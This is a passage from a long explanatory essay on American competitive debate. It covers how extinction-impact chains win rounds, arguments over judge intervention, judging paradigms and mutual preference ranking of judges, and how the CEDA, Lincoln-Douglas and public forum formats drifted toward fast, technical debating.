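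A much lower probability would have been enough for the negative, since anything above one in 800,000 gives an expected toll of more than 10,000. Some debaters also count the people who would never be born, and if extinction would cost a trillion future lives, one chance in 100 million is enough. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* describes the claim that extinction outweighs everything as very common, and usually supported by a card from an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

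It is reasonable to multiply a small probability by a large harm, as people do when they insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. But insurers can estimate the risk from records of past fires, whereas the 0.1% in the debate came from an argument that nobody examined.

These arguments usually depend on a chain of events, like the one in the 2012 final that ran from a lost trade bill to nuclear war. Every step has to happen, so the probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. The table shows the result for five steps ending in the deaths of 8 billion people.

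| Probability of each step | Probability of all five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 2.6 billion |
| 50% | 3.1% | 250 million |
| 10% | 0.001% | 80,000 |
| 5% | 0.00003% | 2,500 |

Now suppose the affirmative answers the argument well enough to convince the judge that each step has a 90% chance of failing. The whole chain then has a one in 100,000 chance of happening, but the affirmative still loses, because 80,000 expected deaths outweigh 10,000 lives saved. To win, it would have to convince the judge that each step has less than about a 6.6% chance of happening.

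Debaters call a reason to vote for their own side "offense" and a reason to think the other side's argument is weak "defense." Many judges hold that defense can reduce a risk but hardly ever bring it to zero, so some "risk of offense" remains. If that risk is of extinction, almost any probability is enough to justify a vote. A judge who accepts any risk at all therefore gives debaters little reason to build a likely chain of events, since an unlikely one that ends in a bigger catastrophe can score higher.

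Reading a card for each step can make a chain of argument seem more likely than it is. *The Wild World of Policy Debate* describes teams with five-step chains accusing their opponents of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that several events together are more likely than one of them alone. When opponents made the same accusation against them, these teams replied that each of their steps was very probable and supported by specific evidence. But even if each of the five steps is 80% likely, the whole chain will probably fail.

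Nobody listening to a debate can tell a risk of one in 100,000 from a risk of one in 10 million, but in the example the negative wins at the first and the affirmative wins at the second. A chain this loose can also run the other way, since a plan that might anger one senator might please another and make war slightly less likely. If the negative is the only side to mention a chain, the flow shows a risk on one side and nothing on the other.

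Ethos Debate has published a short argument for debaters to read aloud, asking the judge to treat ridiculous impacts as having a probability of basically zero. Its reasons include that such arguments often misrepresent their sources, that decades of policymaking have not led to nuclear war, and that the arguments survive only because debaters have so little time to question them. If a team reads it, the judge can apply the standard without stepping in uninvited, but the team has to remember to ask and find the time to do so.

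### Piotrowski's case for intervention

The National Debate Coaches Association's *Judge Intervention Is Good and Inevitable*, a 2026 essay by the high school debate director Bryce Piotrowski, begins with an imaginary public forum round. The affirmative argues, without reading any evidence, that huge data centres use so much water that they will destroy the environment and cause extinction. It adds that extinction outweighs everything because preventing it lets trillions of future people be happy. The negative never answers this argument but is winning the rest of the debate. According to Piotrowski, anyone who would vote negative already accepts that judges should sometimes intervene.

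For readers who would still vote affirmative, the essay shortens the argument step by step. First the affirmative says only that data centres destroy the environment because of water, which means extinction. Then it leaves out the water. The last version is just "data centers", an arrow and "extinction". Judges would differ on when to refuse to vote for it, but Piotrowski is surely right that every reasonable judge would refuse at some point, and would then be doing more than recording what the other side failed to answer.

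The essay also counts it as intervention when judges reject new arguments late in the round, or penalise debaters who discriminate against their opponents or refuse to share evidence. These examples are less persuasive because both teams can know such rules in advance, and a judge can enforce them without forming any opinion about data centres.

Piotrowski's next example is real. At the 2026 Tournament of Champions, an elite high school competition, a team argued about the United States withdrawing from NATO. Piotrowski transcribes the words the team had highlighted to read from its cards. Many were fragments, including "Increased artillery 17-fold" as part of the case that Russia would attack. To support the claim that Congress would say no, the team cited a remark that a Republican senator had defended NATO. Piotrowski complains that the team had not yet turned these claims into a persuasive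 argument, and that other teams read worse evidence, but does not call the claims false or deny that the team could have made such an argument from them.

Such fragments come from the way debaters shorten cards. They keep the whole passage on the page but highlight a few words and read only those aloud, so a careful explanation in the passage can go unheard. The former debater in *The Wild World of Policy Debate* calls this practice an optimisation that everyone accepts because both teams do it.

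Some judges then supply what is missing. Piotrowski describes judges who read the unhighlighted text while taking notes, connect the fragments using their own knowledge of the topic, or wait for a later speech to explain an argument and then treat it as if it had been complete from the start. These judges think they are avoiding intervention, but they are doing one team's work for it. *The Tabula Rasa Myth* (Asafu-Adjaye, 2021) reports the same habit in Lincoln-Douglas. A judge who hears a familiar phrase may fill in the best version of the argument from a debate three years earlier, and the opponent can hardly answer a version that nobody has presented.

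A defender of the strict rule could say that the opponents should point out the gap. Under Jacobs's theory, even a very weak argument needs an answer, but the answer can be that the argument was inadequate on its face. Piotrowski says that in practice, debaters who spend time on this are told that they have offered only "mitigatory defense" and that a risk remains, so a five-second answer to a bad argument works only if the judge gives it full credit.

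Piotrowski proposes counting an argument as complete only if it has a claim, a reason for it and an impact, and the judge can explain it back to the debaters without adding reasoning. Judges should ignore an incomplete argument until the team completes it. If the team does so only near the end of the round, judges should treat the argument as new and therefore too late.

Piotrowski's test would keep out incomplete arguments, including several of the tactics described above, but it would let through false arguments that are fully explained. The sentence about the death drive would fail, because the debater who read it explained only later why it should decide the debate. The spike about frameworks would probably fail too, for the reason Engel gave. But the Facetors Guild argument would pass. The negative states what the letters stand for, explains why that organisation can't carry out the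 plan, and says what the judge should do about it. A judge could repeat all of this back accurately, although it is nonsense. A fully explained five-step chain to nuclear war would also pass.

### Judges' own opinions

Engel goes further. At first, Engel says judges should reject only arguments whose reasons have no link at all to their conclusion, and should not decide whether a link is poor. A few paragraphs later, Engel also lets judges reject arguments that are blatantly false. Some worry that the line between true and false is blurry, but Engel replies that an argument hard to tell from a false one probably shouldn't win rounds anyway. This shift shows why many debaters distrust discretion, since it gives a lot of power to a judge who may be wrong about economics or foreign policy.

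Some judges say openly that they would use this power. The article *At high school debates debate is no longer allowed* quotes the published paradigm of a 2019 national debate champion who, as a Marxist-Leninist-Maoist, refuses to vote for arguments that capitalism is good. A team that drew this judge on the national health insurance topic might have to abandon its best case for private insurance, even if it could defend that case well. Under tech over truth, the team would at least be entitled to win if its opponents had no answer.

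Neither Engel nor Piotrowski defends this kind of judging. Engel warns judges not to use the ballot to vote on which arguments are right outside the round, and a judge who refuses to consider a complete argument is not following Piotrowski's test. But political opinions can affect even an honest attempt to apply the test. Every reason a debater gives is another assertion, and Jacobs points out that debaters can't keep supporting each assertion with another forever. They have to stop at something the listener already accepts. A judge who distrusts government may accept "price controls cause shortages" as a complete thought but want an explanation of "insurers put profit first". A judge with the opposite politics may do the reverse, and neither would feel that they had intervened.

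The strict rule does not keep judges' opinions out either, because a judge who accepts that one side conceded a point must still decide how much the point matters. Asafu-Adjaye judged a round in which the negative spent its last speech arguing that the affirmative's case fell outside the resolution. The affirmative spent 25 seconds defending its interpretation of the topic and the rest of its speech on an impact turn, an argument that the supposed harm was actually good. Asafu-Adjaye thought the impact turn far outweighed the negative's argument and voted affirmative. Asafu-Adjaye then faced a complaint that the affirmative had conceded topicality, which should have decided the round, and a hint that the judge was biased against such arguments. Asafu-Adjaye rejected the accusation but admitted that another judge could have decided the other way.

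Sometimes one team makes an argument, the other fails to answer it, and the first never mentions it again. Debaters call this a double drop, and Jacobs finds no clear answer in the textbooks on whether the argument still counts.

So judges of both kinds have to use their own judgement, but they make different mistakes. A strict judge will sometimes reward an argument that was absurd or barely stated, which every team can predict and prepare for. A judge with more discretion can reject such arguments, but may also reject a good argument because it sounded wrong, and the debaters may not find out until they hear the decision.

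Engel prefers intervention partly because it is an effective deterrent. Engel notes that no debater argues that racism is good, because no judge would vote for it. Judges could probably get rid of the Facetors Guild in the same way. But if enough judges refused to vote for capitalism, debaters would stop defending it just as quickly, whether or not the argument was right.

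## How do debaters adapt to the judge, and choose the judge?

Before a round, debaters read their judge's paradigm, a statement of how the judge says he or she decides debates. At many large tournaments, they have also helped choose that judge by ranking everyone in the judging pool. "Paradigm" also means a general theory of what a debate judge should be deciding, and the differences between these theories show how much a result can depend on the judge.

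### Five judges and one round

Tournament debaters first worked with stock issues, a list of points the affirmative must prove, much as a prosecutor must prove every element of a crime. The affirmative usually has to show that a serious problem exists, that present policy will not solve it, and that the plan would. If it fails on any of these, it loses.

*Forensics as Scholarship* (Goodnight and Mitchell, 2008) describes rival theories of judging that appeared between the 1960s and the 1980s. A policymaker judge acts like a legislator and compares the plan's likely results with those of the alternative. A hypothesis tester treats the resolution as a scientist treats a new claim and asks whether it has survived attempts to refute it. A blank-slate (tabula rasa) judge brings no theory and applies whatever standard the debaters establish. A critic of argument asks which side reasoned better.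 In the game-theory model, debate is a contest whose rules should give both sides a fair chance.

Suppose a round on national health insurance has just ended. The affirmative read a card on how many uninsured Americans die each year and concluded that the plan would save them. The negative replied that many would have died even with insurance, and the affirmative only repeated the figure. The negative also pointed out that any state could insure all its residents without federal help, but never offered this as a counterplan. The affirmative answered only that the states have been slow.

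The negative also argued that insuring everyone would lengthen waiting times, and the affirmative argued this down to a small harm. But longer waits would be a problem under state insurance too. The affirmative pointed out the contradiction and said that a team that contradicts itself should lose, and the negative never replied.

| Judge | Vote | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stock issues | Negative | The affirmative never showed that present policy can't solve the problem, since the states are free to act. |
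| Policymaker | Affirmative | The plan would save some lives, the longer waits would cost fewer, and the states are not acting. |
| Hypothesis tester | Negative | The affirmative gave no good reason why the federal government has to be the one to do it. |
| Blank slate | Affirmative | Nobody disputed that a team that contradicts itself should lose. |
| Critic of argument | Negative | The affirmative never repaired the leap from deaths among the uninsured to lives saved. |

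The negative wins by three votes to two, but a different panel could reverse the result even if the debaters made exactly the same arguments. Many real judges mix these approaches, and two policymaker judges could disagree about how many lives the plan would save. A blank-slate judge might also have voted negative if the negative had spent ten seconds explaining why contradictions don't matter.

### A theory designed to test truth

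Hypothesis testing comes closest to making the verdict a judgement about whether the resolution is true. David Zarefsky, who developed it, was top speaker at the National Debate Tournament as a student and coached Northwestern to the championship in 1974. In a 1983 textbook, Zarefsky and J. W. Patterson described debate as a way to test whether hypotheses are probably true. As in science, the judge starts from doubt, and the side making the claim has to overcome it. People could then act with more confidence on a claim that survived. Zarefsky had gone further in 1976, arguing that a rigorous enough exchange could deserve the same status as the results of a scientific investigation.

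A scientist can test a claim against several rival explanations that can't all be correct. By the same reasoning, a negative team can suggest that the states should provide insurance, that private companies should, and that nobody should, without believing or defending all three. Each suggestion tests whether the affirmative has ruled out that alternative.

In a timed contest, though, these suggestions also suit the familiar tactic of making many arguments and keeping only the one the affirmative answers worst. According to Goodnight and Mitchell, hypothesis testing became increasingly associated with conditional and contradictory arguments and with spreading, while Zarefsky's reasons for it got less attention. They think the theory never reached its potential because people used it only to judge tournament rounds. In 1983, the critic Thomas Hollihan argued that nobody could separate a paradigm's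 value from how debaters used it. His point is hard to dispute, because scientists raise a rival explanation to find out whether it is right, while debaters can benefit from one that simply takes too long to answer.

A different difficulty with the blank-slate approach is that the judge may know the subject. James Paulsen, a law professor and debate coach, judged Lincoln-Douglas rounds on whether courts should try violent juveniles as adults. In *The National Journal of Speech & Debate* (Ritter, Paulsen and colleagues, 2012), he joked about the distress of knowing far more about due process than the debaters, and called tabula rasa "an acutely painful judging philosophy".

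Paulsen also objected to a rule that gave both Lincoln-Douglas debaters an equal burden of proof and neither side the benefit of the doubt. Paulsen pointed out that outside debate, a tied vote defeats a resolution. A hypothesis tester likewise rejects an unproven resolution, because the claim is still in doubt. Under the Lincoln-Douglas rule, a judge who thinks neither debater proved anything still has to name a winner and has no default.

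Few judges are completely blank slates. One University of Oregon judge in *Judge Philosophies* promises to decide as the debaters direct and to avoid using personal opinions, but also sets a condition for voting on procedural arguments. Another, who directs debate at Concordia University Irvine, prefers policymaking and complains that debates about facts and values often lack basic structure. Parliamentary debaters who met both judges would have good reason to present the same material differently to each.

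### Looking up the judge

Tournaments used to print judges' statements, then called judging philosophies, in booklets. Cross and Matlon published an analysis of them in 1978, and in 1983 Henderson and Bowman compared judges' statements with what the same judges later wrote on ballots. The comparison is a useful check, but a close match wouldn't prove that a judge had decided for the stated reasons, because a judge who promises to act as a policymaker can describe any decision in a policymaker's language afterwards.

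Most paradigms are now online. Tabroom, a website for running tournaments, held 47,000 of them by 2023. It dates from about 2000 and has belonged to the National Speech & Debate Association for more than a decade, according to the association's magazine, Rostrum (2025). In November 2024, the association's rules committee voted 15–0 to require public forum judges at its national tournament to complete a questionnaire about how they judge, starting in 2026. Policy and Lincoln-Douglas judges already had to complete one, according to the committee's minutes (National Speech & Debate Association, 2024).

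*At high school debates debate is no longer allowed*, a 2023 article by the former debater and coach James Fishback, describes a typical student pacing the halls before a round and reading the judge's paradigm on a phone. The student slows down if the judge dislikes spreading, and spends longer on impacts if the judge wants to hear why an argument matters. The article quotes the paradigm of a trial lawyer of 25 years, who wants qualified sources and comparisons between arguments and tells debaters to take nothing for granted. A team that had planned to argue a five-step chain to nuclear war would have good reason to reconsider it for this judge.

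The National Speech & Debate Association encourages debaters to adapt to their judges. Its *Judge Paradigm Standards* (2025) cites Aristotle on the need to adjust a speech to its audience, and suggests that judges describe their experience, their note-taking and the speed they can follow. Adapting can make debates better, since a judge who understands an argument is more likely to notice what is wrong with it. But a debater can also learn from a judge's paradigm which bad arguments will work. Debaters who read "tech over truth" know they must answer every argument, but a team with a few absurd arguments also knows that this is the round to use them.

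### How teams rank their judges

Debaters have less need to adapt if they can get a judge who already likes what they do. College tournaments first gave teams strike sheets to reject some judges for the knockout rounds. Later they let teams rank judges for the preliminary rounds, and computers made the sorting practical, as Southworth recalled.

Most large tournaments that do this use mutual preference judging, in which the organisers try to find a judge whom both teams ranked equally. Jim Menick, a Lincoln-Douglas coach for 20 years, explained the procedure in Rostrum's *Mutual Judge Preference is a Good Thing* (2013). In the week before the tournament, each team sorts all the judges into tiers, usually from 1 for the best to 6 for a strike, which means the team refuses that judge. Each tier has a fixed size, so a team can strike only a limited number of judges. The organisers separately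 remove judges with a conflict of interest, such as a former coach of one of the debaters.

Once the organisers have paired the teams, software compares the two lists. In this invented example, a fast team meets a slow one.

| Available judge | Fast team's rank | Slow team's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Former college debater | 1 | 5 |
| Coach who accepts both styles | 2 | 2 |
| Recent graduate neither team knows | 3 | 3 |
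| Coach who dislikes speed | 5 | 1 |
| Parent volunteer | 6 (strike) | 2 |

The software assigns the coach who accepts both styles. If that coach is busy, the teams get the recent graduate. But if the slow team never submitted a list, the software uses only the fast team's list and assigns the former college debater.

When no judge is ranked equally high by both teams, tournaments disagree about whether to prioritize equal rankings or higher ones. Some prefer a judge whom one team ranked 1 and the other ranked 2 to a judge whom both ranked 3, because they assume a 3 is less competent. The debate league FGCCFL took the opposite view in a pilot for 2024–25. Coaches graded judges A, B, C or strike, and the league's *Mutual Preference Judging* states that a judge with two Cs will be chosen over one with an A and a B.

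Menick explains that organisers usually assign judges first to debaters who have lost twice and would be out of contention after another loss, then to those with one loss, then to the undefeated, and last to those who have already lost three times. The FGCCFL pilot instead gave priority in later rounds to teams with no losses or one. Under both systems, judges whom most teams rank low tend to end up with debaters who have little or no chance of advancing.

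The National Debate Tournament (2025) gives teams even more control in its knockout rounds. Each team ranks every judge, and at least the bottom 20 count as strikes. Organisers use the rankings to propose a panel of nine, and each team's coach must approve at least seven. Each coach can therefore reject at most two, which leaves at least five judges, the minimum for a panel.

Teams care enough about judge assignments to try to predict them. In December 2025 the National Debate Tournament banned teams from using private preference data to make these predictions, including data that people had seen while helping to run other tournaments. It also banned them from building a copy of the tournament with help from the tournament's software providers. Offenders can be removed from the tournament.

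### Who gains from the rankings

Menick defends mutual preference by comparing it with the methods it replaced. Organisers used to put the judges they considered best into the most important rounds, which let one or two people impose their prejudices on everybody. Some tournaments tried averaging all the teams' rankings, but then the majority's taste governed every round. Under mutual preference, a debater who hates a judge's approach can rank that judge low, and any remaining bias should affect both sides about equally.

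That works only if both sides submit rankings. In Lincoln-Douglas, fast, technical debaters from the national circuit were the first to learn to rank judges, while many debaters with a more traditional style did not bother. The circuit debaters got the judges they preferred, and Menick thought this almost guaranteed that their style would win. He compared the earlier evolution of styles to natural selection and called this "genetic engineering." Organisers responded by making coaches label their judges as circuit, traditional or newcomer, so that teams could rank judges they had never met.

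Menick expected that once everyone ranked, debaters with different styles would often face a judge whom both had placed in the middle, and would need to learn to adapt again. *Some interesting statistics on MJP in LD* (2014), a post from the National Debate Coaches Association (NDCA), gives this prediction little support. It covers 2,928 preliminary rounds at four large Lincoln-Douglas tournaments. Both debaters had put the judge in their top tier in 2,538 of those rounds (87%), and in their second tier in another 132. Only about 4% of rounds had a judge whom both ranked third, and at least half of the pairings at that level or worse involved debaters who were already out of contention.

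So many opponents sharing a favourite is surprising, because the top tier contained only 18% of the pool. If each debater had picked nine favourites at random from 50 judges, two opponents would have had at least one in common about 86% of the time, but that judge might have been needed in another round at the same time. The actual figure of 87% therefore suggests that opponents at these tournaments often wanted the same judges. Debaters who already agree about how a round should work will rarely meet a judge who makes them question it.

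Mutual preference lets each team avoid a judge who favours the other side, but neither team has a reason to reject a standard that suits them both. This is its main weakness as a check on bad arguments. If both teams are good at short arguments that opponents tend to miss, both may prefer a judge who votes on them, and a judge who finds such arguments ridiculous will not judge that debate. A judge who wants to hear the best debaters then has a reason to become more like the judges they prefer.

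College debaters protested against mutual preference in the 2010s for a related reason. By then the activity had partly split between teams that argued about government policy in the traditional way and teams that challenged the assumptions of policy debate itself, often from the standpoint of race or identity. Critics told the National Debate Tournament community that mutual preference excluded some perspectives. They said it also let policy teams avoid considering the broader implications of their arguments, since those teams could rank judges sympathetic to such challenges near the bottom.

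The challengers could use the same tool to rank traditional judges low, and it did not shut them out of the top prizes. Non-policy teams from Emporia State and Rutgers-Newark won the championship in 2013 and 2017, respectively. But these wins do not answer the complaint about insulation, because two teams from the same camp can still spend a whole round in front of a judge who shares the premises they most need to defend. The FGCCFL pilot made a small concession to such concerns by slightly favoring what it called "diversity-enhancing judges".

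### Paradigms that rule out political arguments

Some judges announce in their paradigms that they will not vote for certain political positions. Fishback's article made such paradigms a national controversy in 2023. It quoted the Marxist-Leninist-Maoist judge who refused to vote for capitalism, and another who would stop the round and give a loss to any student who described immigrants as "illegal". A third told white students not to make arguments about harms that mainly affect people of color.

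Fishback's main objection is that such statements change what students say even in front of other judges. After reading enough of them, he argues, students stop defending capitalism or Israel because they assume they will lose rounds for it. Matthew Adelstein, a former policy debater, supported this in *Can you still have a debate in high school debate?*, a podcast transcript from the free-speech organisation FIRE. He recalled dozens of paradigms that favoured left-wing arguments and perhaps one that favoured right-wing ones.

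David Schraub (2023), a law professor and former debater, was more sceptical. He noted that Fishback runs a rival debate league and quoted very few current students. Schraub also doubted that debate divides neatly into liberal and conservative arguments, since two students who share conservative premises, or Marxist ones, can still have a valuable round about how best to achieve something. He thought some slant to the left was almost inevitable, given that politically engaged people aged 18 to 24 do much of the judging.

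But Schraub didn't defend the judges in question, one of whom was a college champion, and called judges who effectively let only one side show up "toxic to the enterprise". A coach writing for the Acton Institute, who had taken students to several national-circuit tournaments, likewise thought Fishback was right "in a way".

Neither side has shown how common these judges are. Fishback relies on a figure from Maya Bodnick, another former debater, who found that three in four judges at the most prestigious high school tournament would seriously consider critiques that ignore the topic. This is a poor test of whether a judge is too ideological to be impartial, though Fishback calls it the best one, because a judge can be equally willing to hear arguments for and against capitalism. A better measure would count the judges who refuse to consider one side, and how often that refusal determines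 their votes.

Rankings give students some protection because a team can strike a judge whose paradigm rules out its arguments, but at the four Lincoln-Douglas tournaments strikes covered only 8% of the pool. Public forum debaters couldn't strike judges in 2014 because they got them at random, according to NDCA. If they won the coin toss, they could still choose the side their judge preferred.

Debaters also need judges' paradigms to be honest when deciding whom to strike. Adelstein lost a final high school round in 2022 after the opponents argued that a tweet made Adelstein a racist. Adelstein had written that using slurs is morally disgusting but should be legal and accepted, and later explained that this came from misreading the question. Fishback checked the judge's paradigm and found no sign that the judge would vote on such an argument.

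The National Speech & Debate Association at first responded that paradigms express the views of the people who write them. In a statement quoted in Fox News' *Debate student calls out biased judging for hijacking events*, it added that paradigms help students adapt to a wide range of ideological views, and that every ballot asks judges to remove bias. Schraub had some sympathy, because a national body can't supervise thousands of volunteers. It can at least let students know what to expect, even without being able to guarantee a fair judge.

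The association has since become stricter. Its *Judge Paradigm Standards* of October 2025 tell judges not to state biases about a topic or rule out whole types of argument. A judge may write that fast speech has been hard to follow in the past, but not that fast speakers will always lose. The association now monitors paradigms on Tabroom and may edit or remove those that break its standards.

This could stop a few judges from intimidating students who never meet them, but it can't make those judges impartial. The judge who had told white students which arguments to avoid deleted the passage in 2023, before the new standards existed. When Fishback asked why, the judge replied that the idea was still there, but a student assigned that judge the following week would have found no warning of it.

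## Did new debate formats bring back ordinary persuasion?

They did for a while. Between 1971 and 2002, American coaches who disliked fast, technical debate started three formats for ordinary listeners. The Cross Examination Debate Association (CEDA) served colleges, while Lincoln-Douglas and public forum served high schools. Debaters in all three spoke more slowly than policy debaters at first, but they later sped up, at least at the most competitive tournaments.

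In *300 Words a Minute, and Going Nowhere*, McCordick (2017) gave a debater's account of the high school part of this history. According to *America*, the magazine that published the article, he and his teammates at Regis High School in New York had won a national championship that year.

Some of McCordick's figures are wrong. He says policy debate spread through high schools only in the 1970s, but 49 schools from 17 states sent students to a national debate championship in 1931, according to the National Speech & Debate Association's *History*. His dates imply that a new format became incomprehensible in under ten years, but high school debaters had been competing nationally for almost half a century before the 1979 complaint that led to Lincoln-Douglas. He also puts conversational speech at about 60 words a minute, less than half the usual estimates, which exaggerates how unusual fast debate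 is.

### A slower kind of college debate

Jack Howe and five other coaches founded CEDA to protest the style of the National Debate Tournament circuit. It began in September 1971 as the Southwest Cross Examination Debate Association and dropped "Southwest" in May 1974, according to its constitution (2022).

Monroe's undergraduate thesis, *A Call For Criteria* (1992), summarised the aims that Howe set out in a 1981 article, "CEDA's objectives: lest we forget". A good CEDA debater would carry hundreds of quotations instead of thousands, reason without one where reasoning was enough, and make fewer points if there wasn't time for them all. Speeches would also include introductions, conclusions and some humour. Howe's title suggests he may already have thought that people were forgetting these aims.

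Howe also asked judges to be forgiving when a speaker ran out of time to answer an argument. If judges had reliably done this, debaters would have gained much less from spreading. But this was only a request, and CEDA's firmer rules covered other matters. CEDA used two topics a year instead of one, debated values instead of government policies, and awarded points to schools instead of individual teams. Its founders relied on coaches who shared their tastes to keep the speeches slow.

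The new format worked for at least a decade. CEDA grew from 18 schools in 1971 to 300 by 1985. *Intercollegiate Forensics in the 1980s*, a 1983 paper by Brooks, a debate director who had entered teams in both CEDA and National Debate Tournament events, reported that CEDA speeches were still at least understandable to a general audience. National Debate Tournament speeches had become much faster.

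Brooks, however, found CEDA debating weaker in analysis and evidence, and he thought its founders had objected to almost nothing except delivery. Advice to talk more slowly and use humour did not amount to a theory of how to judge an argument. His teams received ballots that rejected an argument for being an "NDT argument", meaning one that belonged at the National Debate Tournament, and he could not work out what the difference was supposed to be. Debaters could see that some judges disliked the older style, but they had no way of learning which arguments those judges would reject.

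According to Monroe, who competed in CEDA himself, by the early 1990s it was hard to tell the two kinds of debate apart by how people spoke. He thought CEDA had been speeding up since it began. Arguments about enormous catastrophes had also become dominant, and his glossary gives nuclear war, new epidemics and an ice age as typical examples. A case he and his partner wrote in 1992, on whether advertising degrades the quality of life, shows what had survived of Howe's programme. It opens with a small joke about who is sitting and who is standing, then supports nearly every point with a quotation.

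CEDA broke away from policy debate, but it now describes itself as the main national association promoting college debate on policy topics, and it sets the yearly topic together with the National Debate Tournament's committee. Its official aims changed less than its debates did. After more than 25 years, Simerly could still write in *Speak a new world!* that CEDA had always stressed a balance between analysis, evidence and delivery. Corbit (2017) reported in a dissertation on debate judging that many scholars considered college debate closed to outsiders.

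### Lincoln-Douglas

McCordick traces Lincoln-Douglas debate to an executive of Phillips Petroleum, which had helped pay for the high school nationals since 1973–74. The executive watched a debate at the 1979 championship, could not understand it, and complained to the National Forensic League's council. The council responded by creating a new event named after Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas's debates over slavery.

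The official dates for the event's start differ slightly. A National Speech & Debate Association timeline places its debut at the 1979 nationals but lists Mary Ambrose of Omaha as its first champion in 1980. The association's *History* gives the school year 1979–80. If the council acted on a complaint about the 1979 tournament, the 1980 title is the better starting point.

With Lincoln-Douglas, the league tried to change how students debated by changing the topics. A question such as whether it is right to kill one innocent person to save several others requires less research than a year-long topic on federal policy. Like CEDA, Lincoln-Douglas depended on judges continuing to want persuasive speeches.

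Many eventually stopped wanting them. By 2000, McCrady was complaining about a case read so fast that he could hardly take notes. Three years later, the league's own magazine published a more damaging attack by a former debater who had won more national-circuit titles than anyone in the history of Lincoln-Douglas and was now studying for a doctorate in philosophy. He called his four years in the event the most valuable academic experience of high school, but was no longer sure that it did more good than harm to many of the students he watched.

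Most of the essay is about reasoning. He wrote that a normal educated listener would finish many knockout rounds without hearing a good reason to think the resolution true or false. Debaters read lists of trivial objections written by their coaches, hoping the opponent would miss one. They argued that A causes B, B causes C, C causes D and D reduces "societal welfare", and made these chains so long and numerous that nobody examined any single link. Later in the round they referred to a card by its author's surname alone, and some leading judges accepted the surname as a reason to vote. Other debaters bought ready-made arguments by mail from college students, some of whom then judged rounds in which their customers read those arguments.

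He admitted that his evidence was anecdotal, and a champion may remember his own era too fondly. But he had competed in the early 1990s and wrote that the skills he taught at summer institutes had won rounds until fairly recently. If he was right, Lincoln-Douglas kept much of its original character for at least ten years, then lost it at the top tournaments during the following decade.

He blamed coaches for this and excused the students. Coaches were tired of judging, so they hired college-age former debaters to replace them. He thought these judges were very bright but had become bored with ordinary arguments about the topic and were drawn to theory and novelty. Tournaments then let teams rank and strike judges, which removed many of the people who might have objected. An acquaintance who had criticised the new style volunteered at a large Texas tournament he had once won, and teams struck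 him from every panel on the last day.

### Public forum bans the experts

By 2002, the National Forensic League had much the same complaint about both of its debate events, policy and Lincoln-Douglas. In *NFL's New Debate Division*, Roberts (2002) wrote that both had filled up with code words and that debaters often talked too fast. He had joined the league's board the year it established Lincoln-Douglas, so he had watched that earlier remedy from the beginning.

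McCordick credits Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, with pushing for something new, and for a time the event was called Ted Turner debate. But Roberts did not mention Turner when announcing it, and the league also had its own reasons. About 600 of its roughly 1,700 schools did policy debate, and the number doing so was falling fast. The league needed about 5% more revenue every year to stay level. It also had nothing to offer television, even though the national spelling contest was televised.

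The rules Roberts described were much stricter than those of the earlier formats. A round took 33 minutes. Topics changed every month and required no plan, and students could research them from news programmes and magazines. Each side ended with a one-minute "last shot" on a single issue, and a speaker who raised a second issue lost the debate. A team could win every issue and still lose if it communicated badly.

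The league also tried to control who judged. Roberts wanted librarians, business people, members of service clubs and other citizens who vote and sit on juries. College debaters, former debaters, and coaches who were not classroom teachers were not supposed to judge.

Henson (2002), in *The Controversy*, objected that this excluded anyone qualified to judge a debate. Henson coached Lincoln-Douglas, had competed in it, and had debated policy in college, each of which disqualified him. He predicted that the event could never improve, because its own former competitors would be unable to return as judges.

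The ban had gaps from the start. Durkee (2003), in *Ted Turner Debate*, explained that coaches who taught in classrooms could judge throughout the season, and so could people who judged only the new event. Durkee welcomed this because these regulars would develop shared customs. But somebody who judges public forum every weekend for three years is no longer much like a juror. Smith (2003), in *Musings on Ted Turner Debate*, asked how long it would be before the event had its own expert judges, and guessed that summer institutes would start teaching it within months.

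In 2017, McCordick still thought public forum was by far the easiest kind of debate to follow, but he wrote that it had become noticeably faster and more crowded with evidence. Piotrowski's 2026 essay for the National Debate Coaches Association describes national tournaments where judges were expected to handle speed and many read the speech document while barely listening. The 2002 rules asked people like Piotrowski, a former college debater, to stay away. He also thinks evidence has generally improved, and that the best public forum debaters of 2016 would struggle to reach the knockout rounds of a national tournament today. The one-minute "last shot" is now a two-minute "final focus."

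| Format | Began | How it was meant to stay accessible | Who reported the change | Years after founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEDA | 1971 | Value topics; coaches who wanted slower speeches | Monroe, early 1990s | About 21 |
| Lincoln-Douglas | 1979–80 | Questions of values; one speaker a side | McCrady, 2000 | About 20 |
| Public forum | 2002–03 | Citizen judges; short speeches; monthly topics | McCordick, 2017 | About 15 |

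The last column shows when somebody described the change in print, and debaters must have started speeding up earlier. These three numbers therefore don't show that new formats are going wrong more and more quickly.

### Do the judges explain it?

Public forum helps rule out uneven speech times, which rush the first affirmative rebuttal in policy debate, as the explanation for fast speaking. Public forum teams in 2002 took turns giving speeches of equal length, and the event still became faster. When judges reward extra arguments, a time limit seems to be enough to make debaters speed up.

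Debaters slow down for judges who can't follow them. Rick Brundage, who defended debate in a reply to McCordick's article, had seen intelligent parent judges follow rounds at about 200 words a minute without trouble. He wrote that even the fastest successful debaters know they may have to adapt to such an audience, and that debaters save their doomsday arguments for judges willing to hear them. This is only one person's observation, but it compares the same debaters before different judges, so differences in talent or training can't explain the change in how they argue.

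Comparisons between whole circuits are harder to interpret. Smith reported that the California state final in policy and Lincoln-Douglas used four coaches and three lay judges, none of them college students or paid. Four votes won the round, so a team could ignore the lay judges only if it convinced every coach. Smith also wrote that, apart from a handful of schools, California had always been rather provincial in policy debate. Its panels may have kept debaters slower, but a state where most schools already disliked the national style would also have been more likely to choose them.

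Fast speaking is likewise less common at local public forum tournaments than at top national ones, although the speech times and topics are the same. Local tournaments have more parent judges, but their debaters also tend to be less experienced.

Two college organisations have built lay judging into their design. Underberg writes in *The National Educational Debate Association* that NEDA was founded to promote a particular style of debate. Under its rules, NEDA asks tournament hosts to try to give half of all ballots to lay judges. The International Public Debate Association uses mostly lay judges. According to the encyclopedia entry *International Public Debate Association*, Alan Cirlin, Jack Rogers and Trey Gibson launched it in San Antonio on 15 February 1997, and it favours public speaking and everyday persuasion over evidence and speed.

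This second organisation should be the best available test, since it is several years older than public forum and never relied mainly on expert judges. If its debaters still speak at an ordinary pace, that would be good evidence that lay judges prevent drift. But there seem to be no published speaking rates for its rounds, past or present. Its stated preference for slower debate can't substitute for those figures, because CEDA stated the same preference.

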